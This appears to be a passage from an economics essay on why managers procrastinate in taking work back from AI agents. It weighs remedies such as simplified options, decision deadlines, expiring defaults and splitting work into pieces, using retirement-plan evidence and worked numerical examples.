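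In a group of two, each day of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.5 for the impatient member and by 0.8 for the patient one. They can have 10 units of enjoyment each today or 15 each tomorrow. The 10 today are worth 20 to them together and the 15 tomorrow are worth 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5, so they take the 10. If both dates move one day further away, the smaller reward is worth 10 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 13 and the larger is worth 15 × (0.25 + 0.64) = 13.35, so they prefer to wait. When the day comes, they will switch to the smaller reward. This happens because impatient members care so little about distant dates that patient members determine choices between those dates, while impatient members still strongly influence choices about today.

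Jackson and Yariv prove that every group whose members have different discount factors behaves this way if it maximizes a weighted sum of their well-being. More generally, any consistent collective standard that respects unanimous wishes must follow one member, and majority votes can form a cycle in which each option loses to another. When participants in their laboratory experiments chose on behalf of others who differed in patience, three-quarters showed present bias and fewer than 2 percent were consistent over time.

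The size of the effect depends on how much the members' discount factors differ over the period between decisions. The first day of delay implies a β of about 0.95 for Constantine and Patience, but their discount factors are enormously different for a single day. Two managers might instead have a δ of 0.99 and 0.999 a week. If they decide together every week, the same calculation gives a β of 0.99998, which is practically no present bias. If they decide once a year, their yearly discount factors are 0.59 and 0.95, and the implied β falls to 0.95. Differences in patience might therefore distort an annual budget for taking work back, but they cannot explain why a committee postpones it from one week to the next.

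Groups may have other reasons to put work off. IGC (2024), a research centre on economic growth, describes a field experiment in which 425 community health workers in Pakistan allocated work over three weeks, both alone and in randomly formed groups. The groups were more present biased than the individuals. Because the task involved real effort, the experiment is more relevant here than studies of choices between rewards, although the groups lacked a firm's managers and meeting records.

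None of this shows that groups are naive. Jackson and Yariv's theorems concern what a group prefers at different dates, and a group could foresee the reversal and bind itself in advance. Since people predict other people's delays better than their own, a committee might be more realistic than any of its members about when the work will get done. The committee might also assign the job to one manager, who then puts it off. The individual model would then apply again, except that colleagues can ask the manager why nothing has happened.

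### Cases that fit and cases that do not

All six premises plausibly hold when one person both decides and does the work of changing over, and the AI performs well enough that nobody complains. A teacher might let an AI mark the weekly homework and find that she no longer knows which pupils are struggling. She wants the marking back, but she would first have to write a new marking scheme in one long weekend, and each week of delay does her only a little harm. She could take back one class's marking this Monday, but she doesn't because she intends to redo the whole scheme soon and would rather not explain two changes to parents. No expiring contract or inspection forces her to act. If she is as present biased and as naive as the participants in Augenblick and Rabin's experiment, she could easily put off the change for a school year. The refund manager is a weaker case, because he can take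 back the final check now and the rest of the job later.

The argument fails for a programmer who interrupts an agent or switches approvals back on, because doing so takes too little effort to be worth postponing. It is weak for a bank whose customers complain as soon as its voice bot fails, and for a firm whose AI contract lapses every spring unless a director signs it. In a company that pays a project team to move work between people and software, the director who orders a move has little to put off because the team does the work. A team that leaves its reports with AI for a long time is not procrastinating if it likes the reports, or if it is waiting for a colleague who can write them and arrives in March.

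## Offering several options without inviting delay

The refund manager delays because he has a better option that takes a lot of work, is present biased, wrongly believes he will do the work soon, and has no deadline for deciding. His employer needs to change only one of these conditions. It can offer fewer options, set a deadline, change what happens when nobody acts, or reduce the work. Most evidence about these remedies comes from American retirement plans, where researchers can count the employees who joined. None of the studies below tested these remedies on work delegated to AI.

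### A shorter list with one standard option

The mildest remedy is to keep every option but show most of them later. Sethi-Iyengar and colleagues, who linked longer fund lists to lower participation, suggest that an employer could present ten main funds and put sixty others in a second tier, or list ten funds with an eleventh entry for "many more choices". They did not test either proposal.

*Simplification and Saving* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2012) describes a similar approach at a health services company, where joining the retirement plan normally meant choosing a contribution rate and dividing the money among eleven funds. From 2004, the company regularly gave new employees a card with one rate and one investment mix already filled in. They could join by ticking a box, or make any of the other choices by phone or online. After a year, 42 percent had joined, compared with 22 percent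 of earlier recruits. The effect on people who saw the card was probably larger, because many new employees skipped the session where the company handed it out.

A second company mailed a similar card once a year to everyone not yet enrolled in its plan. Each mailing led about a tenth of them to enrol, and after three mailings enrolment was 21 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been. Many people who ignored the first card therefore accepted a later one.

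The card made joining quicker and made one option stand out. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's model, only the saved effort would matter. The refund manager prefers taking back the whole job (option B) to taking back the final check (option A) wherever B appears on the list, so he would still plan to do B next week. Moving B to a second tier would help him only if he stopped thinking about B.

An IT department could copy the card by preparing one standard way to take work back. A button might make the agent send its drafts to a named colleague, with the permissions already set and the message to staff already written. Beshears and colleagues warn that offering too many ready-made choices would bring the complexity back.

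The standard option should also suit people for years, because many will keep it. Two years after joining, more than half of the new employees who had started at the card's contribution rate still contributed at that rate, although many were missing part of their employer's match. A later prompt can persuade some people to change. The second company sent another card to savers with low contributions, offering to raise their contributions to 6 percent of pay. About 15 percent of the recipients accepted. A manager who has done A could similarly receive a ready-made next step.

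### A date on which people must decide

An employer can also require a decision without recommending one. In an active choice, a person must state a decision by a set date and has no default. Carroll, Choi and colleagues, in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, studied a financial services company that until November 1997 required new employees to return a form within 30 days saying whether they wanted to join its retirement plan. Only about 5 percent failed to return it, although the company imposed no penalty and treated a missing form as a refusal without announcing this. The form came with others that the law required, and the personnel department followed up with anyone who forgot.

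The company then switched to a telephone line that employees could call at any time to join. Three months after starting work, 69 percent of those who had to return the form were in the plan, compared with 41 percent of those who could call. The gap was 17 percentage points after two years and 5 points after three and a half, so the deadline mainly made people join sooner. It does not seem to have made them careless, since on average they chose contribution rates similar to those the later recruits had reached after thirty months.

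The study compares people hired in 1997 with people hired in 1998, but the company also introduced loans and added several investment choices at the same time. Carroll and colleagues believe these changes made the plan more attractive, in which case the deadline's true effect was larger than the measured one.

Another difference, which matters more for AI, is that employees who turned the plan down in their first month expected to wait until the following January for another chance. Carroll and colleagues show that the gap in enrolment lasted well beyond a year, so the wait did not merely shift enrolments by a few months. But a long wait can make a naive person act at once, as the manager of the reporting team would if her only other chance were a quarterly review. The study cannot separate the effect of having to answer from the effect of the wait.

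Asking people about their plans may achieve little if they don't have to decide. At another company, researchers mailed a survey about retirement saving to 1,503 employees who had not joined the plan. Only 123 answered, and 3.3 percent of them (about four people) joined over the next four months, compared with 3.7 percent of those who didn't answer. Reminders worked well in Taubinsky's experiment, but participants had already registered for a short task with a deadline.

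#### A review of standing delegations

Every quarter, a firm could review the work it has delegated to AI and require each team to answer "keep", "take back in part" or "take back in full". The answer has to start the change. At the financial services company, completing the form enrolled the employee, but writing "take back in full" doesn't train anyone to do the work. A naive manager would gladly write it and then postpone the handover. The form should therefore name the people who will take over and the day on which the agent loses its authority.

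A decision to "keep" the current arrangement should normally stand until the next review. Otherwise, the manager can write "keep" while planning to make the change a few days later. The fixed dates should apply only to reorganising the work, and anyone responsible for the agent must still be able to stop it at any time.

Someone other than the manager will probably have to set these dates. Laibson (2018), in *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, points out that naive people see no reason to bind themselves, and that even experiment participants who accept binding commitments are rarely willing to pay for them. Yet firms and universities routinely impose unrequested progress reports and intermediate deadlines. A quarterly review would be another such requirement.

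#### The cost of a fixed date

A date that forces people to act also stops them from waiting for a week when acting is easier. Carroll and colleagues model this by letting the effort of acting vary at random. A person's total loss is the effort she spends when she acts, plus the benefit she gives up while she waits.

The table applies their equation to the manager of the reporting team, who loses one hour each week she waits. The effort averages ten hours and is equally likely to be anywhere in the range shown. Carroll and colleagues assume that people predict their own present bias correctly, but the manager in the table is fully naive.

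| Effort in different weeks | No present bias, free to wait | Naive with a β of 0.8, free to wait | Made to act at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 12 hours | 9.8 hours lost | 13.4 hours lost | 10 hours lost |
| 4 to 16 hours | 7.9 hours lost | 8.4 hours lost | 10 hours lost |

The naive manager acts when the effort required that week is less than β times what she expects to lose by waiting. If the effort ranges from 4 to 16 hours, she expects to lose 8.9 hours by waiting, so she acts in any week that requires less than 7.1 hours. About one week in four does, and forcing her to act sooner would make her worse off.

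If the effort ranges only from 8 to 12 hours, she waits much longer for a week she finds acceptable, and a forced date saves her 3.4 hours on average. A date is also more useful when her present bias is stronger. With a β of 0.5, she would lose about 30 hours even when the effort ranges from 4 to 16.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that active choice works best when people procrastinate strongly and need different things. A default is better when most people need the same thing, or when whoever sets it knows more than the people it applies to. A team usually knows how much of its work it wants back, but may not know which of the agent's permissions are dangerous. The firm's security staff could set a default for the permissions and leave the division of work to the review.

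### A default that acts unless somebody stops it

A stronger remedy is to change what happens when people do nothing. The agent's authority could end on a set date unless someone renewed it. Delay would then return work to people instead of leaving it with AI.

Automatic enrolment applies this idea to retirement saving. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2000) studied a large American company that began enrolling new employees in April 1998 unless they opted out. The company put 3 percent of their salary into a money market fund, a low-risk investment that usually earns little. After 3 to 15 months in the job, 86 percent of these employees were taking part, compared with 37 percent of those hired the year before, measured at the same length of service.

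Most of them also kept the terms the company had picked. Of all the new employees, 61 percent had exactly the default rate and fund, or 71 percent of those taking part. Only about 1 percent of people hired earlier had chosen that combination.

The default also led some people to save less than they would have without it. Madrian and Shea estimate that about 12 percent of the new employees were saving 3 percent of their pay but would otherwise have joined at a different rate, usually a higher one. An AI default could likewise lead a team that would have taken back a whole job to settle for the part that comes back automatically.

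#### How much of the effect lasts

Participation stays high under automatic enrolment, but the advantage over voluntary enrolment shrinks as other employees sign up. *Passive Decisions and Potent Defaults* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2005) describes three firms where more than 85 percent of automatically enrolled employees took part, however long they had worked there. Among employees who had to sign up, participation was 26 to 43 percent after six months and 57 to 69 percent after three years.

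Savings rise much less than one would expect from the participation figures. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) studied nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic increases in contributions, or both. Extrapolating from employees' first year, as early research did, implies that these policies raise saving by 2.6 percent of income. Accounting for what happened after that year reduces the estimate to 0.6 percent.

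Employees without the policies gradually raised their own contributions, and many employees who had them declined the increases. People also changed jobs, often before they had earned the right to keep their employer's contributions, and on average they withdrew 42 percent of their savings when they left. An AI default could similarly lose its effect if a firm replaced the agent with one that started with full authority.

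People seem especially likely to opt out of defaults that ask more of them each year. At 21 firms with automatic increases, an average of 43 percent of employees accepted the first increase, 36 percent the second and 29 percent the third. People might respond the same way to a rule that returned a little more work from AI every quarter. Renewing the agent's authority would take the manager a minute, while approving its refund decisions would take a colleague five hours a week. If the manager can renew by ticking a box, he may do so every quarter while still intending to take the work back.

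#### Returning work to people who are not ready

Automatic enrolment sends money to a fund that is ready to receive it, but an organisation that takes work back from AI may not have people who can do it. If the refund agent lost its authority on 1 May and the shop had trained nobody, customers would wait for their money, or untrained staff would decide their claims badly.

The safest fallback is therefore a small one, such as letting the agent draft every decision while a colleague approves it. Before the date, the colleague could decide a sample of claims without seeing the agent's answers, to test whether she can still do the job. If she can't, the firm could extend the agent's authority for a fixed period and schedule her training at the same time.

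A merely tolerable fallback can prolong procrastination. In Carroll and colleagues' model, people can be worse off with a moderately unsuitable default than with a very unsuitable one, because only the very unsuitable one makes them act quickly. For some groups, the best default is therefore near one extreme of what people want, because those it suits badly soon opt out. A shop could choose a fallback that is safe for customers but tedious for the manager, which would give him more reason to arrange something better. However, his staff might stop reading the claims they approve.

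### Less work, or work in smaller pieces

A firm can also make the thorough option less work. The agent that now decides refunds could write down the rules it follows, collect difficult past claims for training, and draft the new procedures. Cutting B from sixty hours to twenty would get the naive manager with a β of 0.7 to do it, but only if A were not already in place. The firm should therefore offer this help before it introduces A, or cut the work further.

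The agent's written account may also be incomplete or wrong, and staff who learn only from it would repeat its mistakes. An experienced employee should check the training cases, which uses up some of the time saved.

If the amount of work cannot be reduced, the firm can divide it into equal weekly parts. The firm rather than the manager should set the schedule, because a naive person tends to leave the heaviest part until last and then postpone it. Splitting the work also delays the benefit if nothing improves until the last part is finished.

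### Help at sign-up or at renewal

An outside company that supplies the AI can respond to any of these rules by changing its prices. *The Timing of Choice-Enhancing Policies* (Murooka and Schwarz, 2017) models a firm that sells an introductory package followed by a service that renews automatically. Some customers are naive and present biased, and the others have no present bias. Customers can switch to a cheaper rival at sign-up or just before renewal, but switching takes effort both times.

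The firm can charge a moderate price that keeps everyone, or it can combine a low introductory price with a high renewal price. The second option keeps only naive customers, who expect to leave before the renewal but don't.

Suppose half the customers are naive with a β of 0.7, and switching is as unpleasant as paying 20 dollars at either point. The firm earns most by charging everyone a total of 20 dollars above its costs. If a regulator then halves the effort of switching at sign-up, customers without present bias would leave if the total were more than 10 dollars above cost, so keeping them becomes less profitable.

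The firm therefore sets its prices for the naive customers. It sells the introductory package for about 6 dollars below cost and the renewed service for about 29 dollars above cost. The naive customers now pay about 23 dollars above cost in total, 3 dollars more than before the regulator tried to help them.

The total would have stayed at 20 dollars above cost if the regulator had halved the effort only at renewal, and fallen to 10 if it had halved both. With other numbers, easing both can backfire too. In Murooka and Schwarz's model, making it easier to switch just before renewal never leaves consumers as a group worse off. The same holds in a version where customers pay too little attention to later prices instead of being present biased.

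This applies most directly to small firms that buy an AI service on standard terms with automatic renewal. A regulator could require the supplier to explain, shortly before renewal, how to cancel and retrieve the firm's records. A bank that negotiates its own contract is in a different position because the supplier can set the bank's price separately. When a manager changes what an agent does under an existing contract, there may be no price to adjust.

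The model is also about switching suppliers, which may leave all the work with AI. An easier cancellation page does not train anyone to decide refunds. Easier switching later is not harmless in every model, since it can raise prices in Andre and colleagues' model.

A stricter rule would end the contract unless the customer renewed it. Murooka and Schwarz warn that procrastinators could then lose a service they want to keep. If a shop that depends on its refund agent lost it this way, the work would return to people who are not ready for it, with no agent left to draft the decisions.

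### What people lose when options disappear

A firm could remove B so that the manager had only A. If his β is 0.7 and he could never do both, this would help him, because B keeps him from doing A. But if he can do A now and B later, he already does A, so removing B gains him nothing and takes away the chance that he will do B in a quiet week. Removing B would help in that case only if A took so long that he would skip it while waiting for B.

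Other people would lose a lot if the firm removed B. A naive manager with a β of 0.95 does B at once, which is worth 930 hours to him under ordinary discounting, compared with 296 for A, so he would lose 634 hours. A sophisticated manager with a β of 0.7 finishes B by the third week, so he would lose over 600. The firm would have to know its managers' β to tell whom it was helping, and published estimates of β for effort vary too widely to provide that.

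Needs differ even among equally patient people. One team may want the agent to keep collecting figures but write nothing, while another may want help only with the wording. A menu designed for the typical team would suit neither.

Some options are valuable even though people hardly ever use them. A shop may need to take back every refund decision overnight only if its AI agent starts paying fraudulent claims. If the shop has removed that option and let the necessary skills lapse, it may then have to stop paying refunds altogether. In Kleinberg and Oren's model, a person may also begin a task because of an option they never end up using.

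Choosing which steps to remove can be hard even for someone who knows a person's β exactly. Susanne Albers and Dennis Kraft proved in 2016 that, in Kleinberg and Oren's model, it is NP-complete to decide whether removing some steps would get a naive person to the goal for a given reward. For a large project, a planner may therefore have to search through an enormous number of combinations.

Short menus don't have this problem. Nine options have only 512 combinations, and in O'Donoghue and Rabin's model the planner doesn't need to check them all. For a naive person, the planner can test each option as if it were the only one, then keep the most valuable option that she would do at once. The planner needs to know her β to do this, and that is harder to find out.

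Listing an option second avoids most of these losses, because patient people can still find it and anyone can use it in an emergency. But listing it second does less for a naive person who already has it in mind. A firm can go further by offering the laborious option only at reviews, while keeping the quick options and the stop button available every day.

### Options A and B under four designs

The table compares four ways of offering A and B to the head of customer service. He is fully naive, his δ is 0.99, and he can do A first and B later. The figures in brackets show the result's long-run value in hours, under ordinary discounting. In the designs with a fallback, somebody else arranges A and he does not renew the agent's authority.

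| Design | If his β is 0.7 | If his β is 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Both options open every week, with A marked as standard | A at once, never B (296) | B at once (930) |
| Quarterly review at which he must act on his answer, with no changes in between | B at once (930) | B at once (930) |
| Automatic fallback to A, with B as one job of 60 hours | A, never B (297) | B at once (930) |
| Automatic fallback to A, with B as five weekly jobs of 12 hours | B in five weeks (904) | B in five weeks (904) |

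The quarterly review works because he can no longer plan to do B next week. If he does A now, he has to wait thirteen weeks for B, and he values that plan at 596 hours and doing B at once at 633. But if the review fell in a bad week, when B would take 90 hours, he would still value doing B at 603 hours and would go ahead. Doing A then and B the following week, if that week were ordinary, would have lost him only about eight hours and saved him thirty, but the rule does not allow it.

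With the fallback alone, a manager with a β of 0.7 keeps A and never does B. He finishes B if the firm divides it into five parts, but he would put off even the first part if the firm divided it into four weeks of fifteen hours. The more patient manager would have finished B in the first week without the schedule, so he loses 26 hours under it. A firm that does not know which kind of manager it has might accept that loss, because a colleague approves every refund even if the manager abandons the schedule halfway.
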